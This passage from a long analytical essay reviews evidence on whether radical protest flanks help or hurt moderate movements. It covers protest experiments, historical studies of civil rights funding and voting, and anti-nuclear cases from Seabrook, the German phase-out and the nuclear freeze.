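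Two of those three researchers, Feinberg and Willer, later wrote the radical flank paper with Simpson. The two papers' findings about moderates are compatible, because the earlier experiments asked people about a movement whose extreme protesters they had just learned about, while the later ones asked about a separate, milder group. The papers conflict on support for the cause, which extreme tactics reduced in the earlier experiments. In the later ones, they made no detectable difference to climate policy support or animal rights attitudes.

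Recent German research is consistent with the later work. *How Confrontational Protest Shapes Public Opinion* (Saldivia Gonzatti, Schürmann and colleagues, 2026) combines two surveys with two experiments. People who read about ordinary demonstrations felt more sympathy for the climate movement and supported it more than a control group did. Reading about blockades and attacks on art lowered both, but neither kind of protest changed support for the movement's policies. Joly and colleagues likewise found that people rated the protesters' demands the same whether or not the protesters had blocked the road.

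Saldivia Gonzatti and colleagues found that the loss of sympathy came mainly from left-leaning people. Support among right-leaning people was already low and did not change. This agrees with Dasch and colleagues' American study, in which sympathizers judged violent tactics more harshly than others did. It also agrees with an exception that Joly and colleagues noticed among Green voters, who rated the blockade lower when a driver attacked the activists. Confrontation may therefore lose a movement the most sympathy among the people who would otherwise be easiest to recruit, although in Germany it did not reduce their agreement on policy.

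Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 people in a politically representative British sample. Participants read about either a rally with placards or activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building. In both experiments, readers thought the activists at the building were less moral than those at the rally and supported them less. In the British experiment, people who read about the blockade also reported more concern about climate change, and stronger intentions to act, than people who read about the rally. The title of Nylund's paper refers to reduced "movement support," but Nylund told Anthropocene that support fell for the activists using the disruptive tactics and held up for the wider movement.

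The French experiment is again the exception. Extreme protest lowered both support for climate policies, such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and willingness to join the movement, and more extreme actions lowered them further. With 8,001 participants, the experiment could detect declines that a study of 511 people would miss. The null results elsewhere may therefore partly reflect harms too small for those studies to detect. They are good evidence against a large backlash on policy but weak evidence against a slight one.

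*Do Words Matter?* (Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma, 2026) measured donations, whereas the measures above all record what people say. Its 1,907 British participants earned up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of digits and read one news report, neutral or negative in tone, about climate activists whose behaviour was either moderate or radical. They could then give part of their earnings to a climate charity.

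Readers of the neutral reports gave 22.85% of their earnings and readers of the negative ones gave 20.22%, a gap that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). The activists' tactics mattered less. People gave 22.12% after reading about moderate behaviour and 20.94% after reading about radical behaviour, although they thought the radical behaviour much less acceptable. Negative coverage hurt moderate and radical activists about equally. The experiment does not test a radical flank effect, because no participant compared two groups and giving to a charity is not the same as supporting an activist group or a policy. It is still a useful check on the larger claims from both camps, because radical tactics changed opinions of the activists a good deal but hardly changed donations.

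People's own reports suggest a much bigger backlash. In the University of Pennsylvania's US survey, *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said disruptive protests reduced their support for efforts to address climate change, and 13% said the protests increased it. But when the researchers prompted people to think about such protests in an experiment, their beliefs did not change. As with the YouGov question about Insulate Britain, many people seem to be expressing annoyance with the protesters when a pollster asks about the cause.

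Some activists hope that harsh treatment will win the public over, as attacks on peaceful marchers did for the American civil rights movement. The German evidence is discouraging. The driver's attack in Joly and colleagues' experiment did not raise support for the activists. Sprengholz and Meier (2024), in *Radical Climate Movements*, told 1,132 people that the state was treating Last Generation, the German road-blocking group, either severely or leniently. Participants then decided how to split a possible €100 prize between themselves and the group. Those told of severe treatment donated no more, even if they wanted stronger climate policy. Harsh treatment apparently wins sympathy only from people who see it as harsh, and only 47% of those who wanted stronger policy thought the treatment strict after reading that it was severe.

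### The balance of the evidence

Chamberlain and Madsen systematically reviewed the research on radical flanks in 2025. According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, they conclude that a flank can strengthen or weaken moderates and usually does one or the other. Many of the studies found a benefit. Moderates can benefit even if the public dislikes the radicals, as long as people find the radicals' concerns understandable and don't think their actions cross a moral line. When a flank uses violence, Chamberlain and Madsen write, "a negative radical flank effect seems more likely."

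This conclusion is puzzling for two reasons. First, null results are not rare among the experiments here, since the French study, Joly and colleagues' study and Kane's study all found no gain for moderates. Journals tend to prefer positive findings, which may have made null results look rarer than they are. Second, the warning about violence seems at odds with the laboratory evidence. Moderates gained most clearly in two experiments with violent radical flanks, one that threw stones at cars (Simpson and colleagues) and one that injured a guard (Dasch and colleagues).

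The most likely explanation is that participants read a simplified description of each group, which left out the hostile opponents and police repression that a violent flank can bring on moderates in real politics. The tactics people find morally unacceptable may also vary by country. Hendrik Meyer, who studies German coverage of climate protest, suggested to Climate Matters that blocking cars may offend Germans the way violence offends people elsewhere.

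The best estimate is that support for moderates rises slightly in favourable conditions and does not change in many others. In the table, "gain" refers to support for the moderate group, and a dash means there is no result or figure.

| Study | Design | Size | Effect on moderates | Effect on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | Experiment, US | 1,116 | Small gain | No change |
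| Simpson and colleagues, climate | Preregistered experiment, US | 1,656 | Small gain | No change |
| Dasch and colleagues, catering | Preregistered experiment, UK | 485 | Larger gain | – |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | Preregistered experiment, US | 455 | No clear gain overall | – |
| Kane | Replication of the catering experiment, US | 127 | No gain | – |
| M25 survey | Panel before and after a blockade, UK | 1,415 | Up 3.3 points, cause uncertain | – |
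| *They’re going too far* | Preregistered experiment, Austria | 1,407 | Gain only with distancing | – |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Preregistered experiment, France | 8,001 | No gain | Lower support for climate policies |
| Joly and colleagues | Preregistered experiment, Germany | 1,698 | No change | No change |
| Saldivia Gonzatti and colleagues | Two surveys and two experiments, Germany | – | – | No change |
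| Nylund and colleagues, in Anthropocene | Two experiments, Australia and UK | 178 and 511 | – | More concern and intention to act (UK) |
| Bechtoldt and colleagues | Preregistered donation experiment, UK | 1,907 | – | No significant change in donations |

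## Do radical flanks change funding, votes and political outcomes?

Experiments measure little beyond opinion, while grants, elections and laws take years to change. Researchers who study those outcomes must rely on the historical record, where radical flanks did not arise at random, so their results are harder to interpret.

### Money

Haines was the first to study radical flank effects systematically, though others had noticed similar effects in the feminist, labor and anti-nuclear movements. In a 1984 article and then in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* (1988), he tested the common view that Black militants had harmed the civil rights movement. He ranked seven organizations from moderate to radical: the National Urban League, the NAACP, the NAACP's Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership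 Conference, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). He traced how much money each received between 1952 and 1970 from outsiders such as foundations, churches, unions, companies and the government. If militancy hurt the moderates, their outside income should have fallen as the movement became more militant.

The moderates' income grew from 1957 onwards, while CORE and SNCC lost income after 1965. The sociologist Craig Jenkins, endorsing Haines's book, wrote that it had shown "beyond a doubt" that radicalism had a net beneficial effect on the movement's victories.

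Nearly half of the data is estimated or missing, so it cannot support that much certainty. Morgan also points out that Haines has no income data for the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, whose growing appeal is central to his explanation. The moderates' income started to rise in 1957, years before the big urban riots and Black Power, so these cannot have started the trend.

They may still have accelerated it, since the moderates began with very little. Most of the 12,000 foundations in mid-century America ignored the cause, according to *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (Dobson, 2014). A former deputy director of the Legal Defense Fund recalled that in the 1950s a $100 gift was big and a $1,000 gift was "tremendous."

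The best evidence of what donors were thinking comes from the Ford Foundation, then the world's richest. Its grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% of its domestic program spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Big Philanthropy and Social Justice*. The Urban League received by far the most of any group, just over $4 million a year by 1970. As riots peaked in 1967, uneasy Ford staff tried to strengthen the movement's moderate groups to temper the extremes, which is the motive Haines's theory requires.

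But Ford had reasons to give money besides the riots. In 1965 Christopher Edley, its first Black program officer, argued that the foundation should help implement the new Civil Rights Act. Ford's president at the time was wary of the subject, but McGeorge Bundy, who took over in 1966, called full equality for Black Americans the country's most urgent domestic concern. The Urban League had also received money from other foundations for years. Ford might well have given it much more even without any riots.

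Ford also funded some radicals in the hope of changing them. In 1967 it gave $475,000 to CORE's Cleveland chapter, after writing that it wanted to help such groups fashion "rational, goal-oriented programs of constructive action." The grant paid for a voter registration drive that caused a public outcry, and by 1969 Bundy was answering to the House of Representatives.

Funders can also change what moderates work on. The Rockefeller Archive Center cites Megan Ming Francis, who argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that a foundation's money had earlier shifted the NAACP's focus from lynching to education, which she calls "movement capture." If radicals frighten donors into funding moderates, the donors may also get more say over what the moderates ask for. Researchers who measure only the moderates' income would count this as a gain.

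### Winning

William Gamson tested more directly whether militants help moderates win. His study, first published in 1975, randomly sampled 53 groups that mounted challenges in the United States between 1800 and 1945. According to Chenoweth and Schock, Gamson found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when a more militant group was pursuing the same general interests.

Gamson also found that "unruly" groups, which used violence, did better for themselves than nonviolent ones, although he suggested that this might hold only where public sentiment already excused violence. Together, the two findings mean that militants sometimes won without helping the moderates. However, 53 groups are too few to reveal a small effect, and Jack Goldstone suggested in a 1980 reanalysis that the political context mattered more than anything about the groups themselves.

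Chenoweth and Schock compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. Of the 48 campaigns with an armed group operating at the same time, inside or outside the movement, 22 succeeded (46%). Of the 58 without one, 35 succeeded (60%).

That gap of about 15 percentage points could be due to chance. With so few campaigns, the margin of error is about 19 points either way, so the figures are consistent with armed flanks doing serious harm, having no effect or helping slightly. Chenoweth and Schock ran ten statistical models, most with controls for factors such as democracy and population, and all ten showed a negative association, but none was statistically significant. "No general effect" is a fair summary only if it means the study could not detect one. The study gives little support to the view that armed groups usually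 help.

Campaigns with armed flanks averaged about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for other campaigns, after adjusting for the country's population. Participation strongly predicted success. Controlling for it shrank the gap in success rates between the two kinds of campaign to about three points, although participation figures were available for only 80 campaigns. The simplest explanation is that violence deters ordinary people from joining, and the campaign then fails because too few take part.

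Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, used part of a later version of the same dataset to examine what happens during campaigns. A radical flank made state repression more likely and more severe, and was associated with lower mobilization after the repression. Yet it did not necessarily harm the campaign's overall progress. Radical flanks may have some offsetting benefit, or campaigns may succeed despite losing supporters.

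Chenoweth and Schock's four case studies vary in a similar way. The South African government used the armed struggle of the early 1960s to justify a crackdown that devastated the anti-apartheid movement. In the 1980s, the armed wing mostly attacked buildings and its role was largely symbolic. Chenoweth and Schock think it may have helped slightly in that period by inspiring people to join strikes and boycotts.

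### Votes and laws

Moderates can also lose if radicals change who wins elections. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He used the Democratic share of the presidential vote to represent support for the party more aligned with Black interests, and compared counties that had a protest within 100 miles in the previous two years with counties that did not. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, and violent ones cut it by 2.2 to 5.4 points in overwhelmingly white counties.

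Counties near riots might have been turning Republican anyway, so Wasow also used rain, which affected riots but not politics. After the murder of Martin Luther King on April 4, 1968, violent protests broke out in 137 places, about 95% of them within a week. Rain keeps people indoors, so the weather that week made riots more or less likely in different places somewhat at random. Using only the variation in riots that rain explained, Wasow estimated that riots lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 points in counties that were at least 90% white. Rain earlier or later in April, when there were few riots, had no detectable link to the vote.

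This is the most convincing causal design in the historical literature, though the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Simpler comparisons of the same counties gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. Assuming a loss of about two points, Wasow simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the April riots, and the Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the runs. The 75% figure assumes that the two-point estimate is right and that every vote Humphrey lost because of the riots went to Nixon.

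Wasow argues that protests could sway people who never saw them by shaping newspaper coverage. When protesters were violent, the New York Times ran more and longer articles, nearer the front page, even after he accounted for police violence. But violence also changed what the articles were about. In a sample of 3,213 newspaper articles, "march" was about two and a half times as common in reports of nonviolent protests, and "shot" about three times as common in reports of violent ones. When the police attacked nonviolent marchers, the coverage still emphasized rights. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, as police in Birmingham, Alabama, set dogs on children in front of television cameras.

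The votes lost to riots are compatible with Haines's finding that moderates' income rose, since donors and voters are different audiences. The effect on laws is harder to classify. Wasow cites research by Richard Fording, who found that Black political violence led to higher welfare spending under specific conditions, and other work that attributes support for affirmative action to the sense of crisis after riots. Other studies link riots to more spending on police. The 1968 Civil Rights Act, which Congress passed a week after King's murder, banned discrimination in much of the housing market but also contained an anti-riot measure that conservatives had wanted.

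The main wave of riots came too late to explain some of the laws that Haines credits partly to militants. For example, John F. Kennedy announced the bill that became the 1964 Civil Rights Act in June 1963. Dobson attributes Kennedy's decision mainly to nonviolent protest and the violence it provoked, but thinks that Malcolm X "almost certainly" helped by making King look moderate. Malcolm X's influence is plausible, but no comparison case can confirm it.

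### When radicals are a symptom

It is hard to tell from these studies what radicals cause, mainly because a movement's failures or successes may have produced its radicals. The African National Congress, for example, took up arms after years of largely peaceful campaigning against apartheid. Reverse causation of this kind, which experiments avoid, can greatly distort estimates of radicals' effects.

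Suppose there are 200 campaigns and armed groups have no effect on whether they succeed. Half the campaigns are strong, with a 70% chance of success, and half are weak, with a 30% chance. Armed groups emerge in 60 of the weak campaigns but only 30 of the strong ones. On average, 39 of the 90 campaigns with an armed flank will succeed (43%), against 61 of the 110 without one (55%). This 12-point gap is close to the one Chenoweth and Schock found.

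Chenoweth and Schock call this problem perhaps the most troubling in their study. Small campaigns may take up arms to compensate for their size, which would explain why campaigns with armed flanks have fewer participants. They chose four case studies in which the armed group came first or emerged when participation was at its peak, which helps to rule out low turnout as the cause of the violence. But a government's refusal to give way could still have caused both the violence and the defeat.

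Haines's figures may have the opposite problem, because moderates won two major laws, in 1964 and 1965, and donors like to support winners. Edley's case for more grants started from one of those victories. Researchers can use rain to separate cause from effect for a riot that lasts a few days, but nobody has found a comparable chance event that gives one movement a lasting radical wing and leaves a similar movement without one.

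The choice of cases also matters. Much of the research on positive flank effects covers single American reform movements, often famous ones that won a lot. Gamson's random sample avoids that bias, but it ends in 1945, before television became a mass medium. Datasets of major campaigns probably miss many that governments crushed early. Wasow's results come from a period with more than 750 violent protests, and he accepts that only a handful might have had a different effect or none. The political scientist Ryan Enos told Daniela Blei, who wrote about Wasow's paper, that the 1960s riots happened when racial tension was near its peak and were far more destructive than recent ones.

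### From toppling governments to regulating companies

Chenoweth and Schock's study is the broadest of these, but it is a poor guide to regulation. They chose campaigns with maximal goals and counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved all of its stated objectives. By that rule, a campaign for warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements would have failed in 1965, when Congress required them only on packs. Pragmatists seek limited successes and purists distrust them, so a study that counts them as failures cannot show which camp is right.

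Campaigns to regulate an industry also win differently from campaigns to overthrow a government. Mass participation can bring down a government because a regime cannot function without obedient soldiers, workers and officials. A safety rule may depend instead on a committee chair, an agency's lawyers or a company's fear of something worse, and a few thousand well-placed people may be enough to win it. The radical flanks differ too, since those in Chenoweth and Schock's data were armed, and a flank from within the movement counted only if it had killed at least one opponent.

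The findings about violence probably transfer best. Killing or rioting in the name of a regulatory cause would probably bring repression and lose votes, and none of these studies found that violence reliably helps moderates win. The findings don't justify the same conclusion about blockades, which resemble the nonviolent civil disobedience that Wasow found helpful. However, activists who block commuters cannot expect the sympathy that Black students received when mobs attacked them at lunch counters.

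Something similar to Haines's result could also plausibly happen in regulation, since foundations worried about an industry may prefer to fund the group that sounds reasonable. But he ranked organizations by their overall radicalism, so his figures cannot separate the effect of more ambitious demands from that of more confrontational protest. None of these studies compared movements that accepted a weak law with movements that rejected one, so they provide no direct evidence on whether refusing a compromise leads to a better law.

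## Did refusing to compromise help the anti-nuclear movements?

Anti-nuclear activists have split over specific offers, so their history shows more directly whether refusing to compromise helps. In 1978 a protest group in New England had to choose between an illegal occupation and a legal rally. In 1983 supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons had to decide whether a diluted resolution in Congress was worth having. In 2000 the German Greens had to accept or reject a phase-out of nuclear power that would take about two decades. We know what happened after each choice, but not what would have happened if the activists had chosen differently.

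### The Clamshell Alliance at Seabrook

In 1972 the Public Service Company of New Hampshire chose the coastal town of Seabrook as the site for two reactors. Opponents fought the plan in hearings and courts, but some activists thought lawyers would never stop a nuclear plant. *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey 1986), an ethnographic study based partly on the group's meetings, describes how these activists formed the Clamshell Alliance in July 1976 to stop construction by nonviolent occupation. They had a precedent in Wyhl, West Germany, where 28,000 protesters forced their way onto a reactor site in 1975. That occupation lasted more than a year and led to the plant's cancellation.

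The Alliance's first occupation, in August 1976, ended with 18 arrests, and its second, three weeks later, with 180. At the third, which began on April 30, 1977, police arrested 1,414 people. The protesters refused bail, so the state had to hold them in National Guard armories for two weeks before the governor agreed to favorable release terms. Activists around the country founded about three dozen similar groups over the next year.

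Members made decisions by consensus, so any objection could block a proposal. They saw this as part of the cause, because they believed the nuclear industry imposed its decisions on ordinary people and that outvoting a minority of their own members would do the same on a smaller scale. Consensus worked well in the armories, where everyone had the same training and nothing else to do.

By May 1978 more than 5,000 people had trained for a fourth occupation in June. The state attorney general, Thomas Rath, then offered the Clamshell Alliance the site for a legal rally if it called off the occupation. According to the Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath*, a memoir by a coordinating committee member who lived near the plant, the committee at first turned Rath down after its delegates consulted their local groups. The press then carried many warnings of a violent invasion, and all but one of the landowners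 who had promised staging areas withdrew. At an emergency meeting, local members said they could not support an occupation that the town did not want, since the Alliance's founding statement upheld citizens' right to decide their own communities' future. The committee reluctantly accepted the offer, with little time to consult anyone.

About 20,000 people came to the rally, including many local residents who would not have attended an illegal protest, and everyone left on time. But many activists felt betrayed. Some were angry that the Alliance had given up its main tactic, and others were angry that a few dozen people had made the decision for thousands.

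The purists had a good case. The state presumably made its offer because it feared another mass arrest, and each occupation had been roughly eight to ten times the size of the one before. The Alliance gave up that threat and got no concession on the plant, only permission to gather beside it for a weekend. But the threat depended on having somewhere to assemble thousands of people, and without the landowners' fields the Alliance might not have been able to keep the occupation orderly. The memoir concludes that the decision "may not have been 'right'" but was necessary.

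The objection about process is harder to answer. According to the memoir, Rath knew from police spying that the Alliance struggled to reach consensus, and he announced his offer to the media first. A group like this can meet the deadline on such an offer only by breaking its own rules. The state may have gained more from the argument that followed than from the cancellation.

The Alliance never recovered. At a congress in January 1979 it considered 55 proposals and passed none. In March more than 150 members spent a weekend in Worcester, Massachusetts, discussing only its decision rule. They agreed, by consensus, that a 90% majority could settle a hopeless deadlock. Three months later a task force proposed an occupation in which people would cut the fences and wear helmets and gas masks. Some members thought cutting a fence was violence, others thought it put life before property, and neither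 side came close to 90%. The Alliance told the militants to go ahead as a separate organization, which they called the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook. Although the Coalition was more militant, it adopted a 75% rule, which made it easier to outvote objectors.

The Coalition then tried what the purists had wanted in 1978. Its supporters argued in The Harvard Crimson's *Stop Seabrook Oct 6* (1979) that the regulatory process had become a farce and that only direct action by citizens could stop nuclear power. The timing seemed good because the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March had frightened the country. In October 1979, 400 police with water cannons, tear gas and clubs kept 3,000 people off the site. In May 1980, 900 police easily repelled 1,800. According to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, by a former staff member, people now viewed the state's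 behavior more favorably than the demonstrators'.

These failures only partly show what refusing Rath's offer would have achieved. There would have been more occupiers in 1978, with better training, and they would have faced a governor whose heavy-handedness had helped them before. But unlike the occupiers at Wyhl, they would have lacked local support.

The remaining moderates did not distance themselves much from the Coalition either. In January 1980 the Alliance agreed to support any protest without "violence against people," which many members saw as approval of the Coalition's tactics (The Harvard Crimson, *Clamshell Coalition Agrees on Tactics*). This was probably a mistake, judging by the Austrian experiment, in which moderates gained only if they distanced themselves from radicals. Both organizations had stopped meeting by early 1982, although local activists revived mass civil disobedience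 later in the decade.

### What stopped one of Seabrook's two reactors

The utility finished one Seabrook reactor and abandoned the other, so both camps can claim some success. The first reactor got its operating license in March 1990, about eleven years late. The license now runs until 2050, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Seabrook Station, Unit 1*. The question is how much protest contributed to the delay and to the abandonment of the second reactor.

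In *Seabrook*, a history of the project, the energy consultant Bupp (1985) mainly blames mismanagement by the utility and its regulators. The first big delay came from a dispute over two tunnels that would carry seawater in to cool the reactors and return it about forty degrees warmer. The Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, a conventional local group, argued in hearings that the hot water would kill shellfish. The federal Environmental Protection Agency approved the tunnels, rejected them, approved them again, lost in court and approved them a third time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew and restored the construction permit accordingly. Bupp reckons this paralyzed the project from June 1975 to August 1978.

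According to Bupp's chronology, the commission had apparently canceled the permit before police arrested the 1,414 occupiers in the spring of 1977, and work did not resume until August. The League's objections had already stopped the project that the occupiers were trying to stop. At Seabrook, the legal strategy caused more delay than any occupation did, although direct-action groups dismissed it because it had never permanently stopped a reactor.

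Delay added to the cost of the two Seabrook reactors, which were supposed to cost about $900 million. The estimate reached about $2 billion during 1976, before the mass arrest of 1977, and $5.25 billion by the end of 1982. The utility had been charging its customers for part of the construction costs, and a 20% rate increase in May 1977, half of it for Seabrook, caused an outcry. The legislature voted to ban the charge, but Governor Meldrim Thomson vetoed the bill. Hugh Gallen made the charge a central issue in the 1978 election, beat Thomson and signed a new ban. The utility then tried to sell part of its stake, but the accident at Three Mile Island scared off most of the buyers. The utility stopped work on the second reactor in 1983 and went bankrupt in 1988.

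Clamshell Alliance's *Nukes' Achilles Heel* accepts that the project's trouble was financial, but credits activists with cutting off the money. They campaigned against the construction charge. When the utility tried to sell shares to municipal power companies in Massachusetts, veterans of the Alliance went to town meetings and local electric light boards and blocked more than half of the purchase. In 1981 the New Hampshire House voted 168 to 167 against a bill, supported by Gallen, that would have authorized $500 million in bonds for the project.

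This is a much better argument than saying the occupations stopped the second reactor. With a one-vote margin, almost any effort against the bill could have been decisive, and the activists put in a lot. But the argument supports the kind of work pragmatists do. Gallen's election did more than any protest to wreck the project's finances, but he also declared a civil emergency before the Coalition's 1980 occupation and brought in state troopers from four neighboring states, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Antinuclear coalition set for fresh assault on Seabrook*. The occupations may have helped by training people who later went to the town meetings, though angry ratepayers didn't need that training.

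Research on the wider industry also suggests caution about crediting protest with canceled reactors. Adair (2001), in *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power*, argues that the movement arose after the industry had begun its financial decline. Piazza and Perretti (2019) found that reactor cancellations were associated with more protest, because victory emboldened activists. In places with many protests and many cancellations, the cancellations may therefore have caused some of the protests.

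### Germany's negotiated phase-out

The German Greens grew partly out of protests like the one at Wyhl, and in the 1980s they split into two wings. The fundamentalists, or Fundis, thought that a party born of protest would lose its principles in government. The realists, or Realos, wanted to govern with the Social Democrats. Their best-known figure, Joschka Fischer, became environment minister in the state of Hesse in 1985, in a coalition that collapsed in 1987 over a plutonium factory. The most prominent Fundis had left the party by 1991. In 1998 the Greens entered the national government under the Social Democrat Gerhard Schröder, and Jürgen Trittin, from the party's left, became environment minister, responsible for reactor safety.

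The party's demands had already shrunk. Green Left, an Australian socialist newspaper that thought the Greens had betrayed the movement, says the party went from demanding immediate closure of all reactors to accepting closure within eight years just before the 1998 election, 15 years during the talks with the utilities, and at least 25 in the final agreement. The last figure is a little high, because the agreement assumed a 32-year life for each reactor and the newest had started up in the late 1980s, which implies closure around 2020.

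The government and the utilities reached the agreement on June 14, 2000. Blätter's *Ausstieg aus der Atomenergie?* (2000) prints the text, and the details favor the utilities:

- Each reactor received a quota of electricity instead of a closing date. The negotiators took its average output in its five best years of the 1990s, added 5.5%, and multiplied the result by the years left of its 32.
- The quotas came to 2,623 terawatt-hours, about 16 years of output at the rate of those best years.
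- Companies could transfer quotas between reactors, normally from older to newer ones. RWE, one of the utilities, also received 107 terawatt-hours for its idle plant at Mülheim-Kärlich, in return for dropping a lawsuit and its license application.
- The government guaranteed undisturbed operation of reactors that met the legal requirements. It also promised not to try to change the safety standard or to single out nuclear power for taxes.

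In return, the utilities accepted that nuclear power would end and took note of the government's plan to ban new reactors. They also agreed to store spent fuel at or near their own plants and, from July 2005, to stop sending it abroad for reprocessing.

The Greens probably couldn't have gotten much more at the time. CBS News reported that a forced early shutdown would have risked huge compensation claims, and that the conservative opposition was threatening to block any deal in the upper house of parliament. *End to Nuclear Power in Germany* suggests that a deal was possible because neither side had to give up much, since few people expected a reactor to be worth running after 30 years. In terms of the earlier bargaining example, the threat behind the talks was weak, so the utilities did not have to concede much to escape it.

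The purists answered that the threat was weak because the Greens had left themselves unable to carry it out. Green Left's *German Greens* argues that the real choice was between coalition politics and mass action, and that mass action could eliminate the industry.

At a party congress that month, 64.4% of delegates voted for the agreement. In their resolution, they described it as apparently the only way to get any time limit on nuclear power under the circumstances, but complained that it set no final date and closed no reactor before the next election. They also wanted a tax on nuclear fuel, safety rules that would tighten with new knowledge, and continued Green participation in protests. The tax and the safety rules were hard to reconcile with what the government had just promised the utilities.

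The third lasted less than a year. German utilities sent spent fuel to France for reprocessing, and the resulting waste came back by rail to a store at Gorleben in Lower Saxony, where thousands of people regularly tried to block the trains. *Castor* (Speck, 2000), an activist's article named after the transport casks, explains the strategy. Some reactors had run out of storage space and would have to shut down if they could not send away their spent fuel within a few months. By early 2001 France was refusing further fuel until Germany took back its waste, according to Strahlentelex (2001), a German radiation newsletter. One train to Gorleben was therefore holding up the shipments of spent fuel to France.

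This gave the blockaders leverage that didn't depend on votes or public sympathy. It also threatened the agreement, which guaranteed the utilities their transports. In March 2001 a Green congress voted overwhelmingly to oppose blockades of the next shipment, Green Left reported. Four members of the environmental group Robin Wood concreted themselves to the track and stopped the train for a while. Trittin, who had defended the shipment, criticized them for putting a 16-year-old girl in danger, according to the left-wing weekly Jungle World.

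The blockades achieved less than their supporters claim. Green Left says that mass protests stopped waste shipments from 1998 to March 2001. But Speck, who favored the blockades, says that the ban came after radioactive contamination was found on the rolling stock. The agreement then dealt with the bottleneck by requiring plants to store their waste on site. This gave the blockaders far fewer transports, which many of them wanted, but took away their best means of closing reactors.

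Parliament passed the agreement into law in 2002. *Last hurdle taken for Act on phasing out nuclear power* (BMUV, 2002), a press release from Trittin's ministry, acknowledged that the opposition had already announced it would reverse the phase-out. Only two reactors closed while the Greens were in office, Stade in 2003 and Obrigheim in 2005. The 2002 coalition agreement gave Obrigheim two extra years, and the Greens approved it after a heated congress, as DW's *Greens Endorse Coalition Agreement* (2002) reported.

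In the autumn of 2010 Angela Merkel's center-right government extended the reactors' lives by 12 years on average. This seemed to prove the purists right, since the Greens had spent ten years defending a compromise that a new government could undo. The 2002 law had also set production quotas instead of closing dates, which gave utilities a reason to run old reactors sparingly and wait for a friendlier government.

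Merkel suspended the extension after a few months, within days of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, and ordered the oldest reactors offline. On June 30 parliament voted 513 to 79 to close the rest by the end of 2022, this time with a fixed date for each reactor. The Greens argued over this offer too. According to DW, Gesine Agena of the party's youth organization objected that there would be three federal elections before 2022 and that "nothing is irreversible here." Trittin replied that anyone who wanted to be out of nuclear power by 2017 had to vote for 2022, not 2040. The party voted for 2022. The last three reactors shut down on April 15, 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

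A purist can say that the 2000 deal closed almost no reactors, and that the Fukushima accident and a mass movement led to the other closures. Large crowds protested in 2010 against extending reactor lifetimes, and a quarter of a million people marched two weeks after Fukushima. A pragmatist can say that most countries with reactors kept them after the accident. Merkel could change course in three months because Germany already had a phase-out law to return to, and its ban on new reactors had stayed in force through the 2010 extension. The final date was also close to the one that the 2000 deal implied.

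The pragmatists have the stronger case, mainly because Germany's 2000 deal did not demobilize the movement, as purists usually fear a deal will. The movement was as strong in 2010 as it had been a decade earlier, and people who had rejected the deal were free to keep blocking trains. But a phase-out law was not enough on its own. Belgium passed one in 2003, extended the lives of some reactors and repealed the law in 2025. In Germany, the movement made repeal politically risky, and the people who had rejected the 2000 deal did much to keep the movement going.

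### The nuclear weapons freeze

In 1980 the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short appeal asking the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A freeze was much easier for voters to understand than the ceilings and sub-ceilings of earlier arms control. In June 1982 up to a million people rallied for disarmament in New York's Central Park. That November the freeze was on the ballot in nine states and won in eight.

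The demand was radical, since it would have stopped every new weapon Ronald Reagan's administration planned, but the tactics were mild. The dispute in the movement was about what to accept from Congress. In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution that left the two governments to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze. The House rejected a similar resolution that August by 204 votes to 202. On May 4, 1983, after weeks of debate and amendment, it passed one by 278 to 149. Under one amendment, the freeze would lapse unless arms reductions followed within a reasonable time. The resolution asked negotiators to seek a freeze but did not stop any weapon in the meantime.

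On May 24 the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Several Democrats who had voted for the freeze, including Les Aspin and Al Gore, also voted for the MX. They had made their own deal to support the missile if Reagan took a more flexible position in arms talks with the Soviet Union. In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside.

The political scientist David Meyer argues in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that established politicians absorbed the freeze movement. They adopted its slogan, dropped most of its content and drew its supporters into ordinary politics. On this view, the freeze vote made it easier for members of Congress to vote for the MX missile, because they could satisfy the Pentagon after showing constituents that they had backed the freeze. The movement put much of its hope in the 1984 election, which Reagan won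 with 49 states, and it shrank quickly afterwards.

The historian Lawrence Wittner argues the opposite, that the movement changed Reagan's policy even though it lost in Congress. Reagan came to office hostile to arms control, but by 1984 he was talking about a world without nuclear weapons, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. His aides had worried that the freeze would threaten funding for new weapons and perhaps lose them votes in 1984, so they had reason to make him sound more peaceful.

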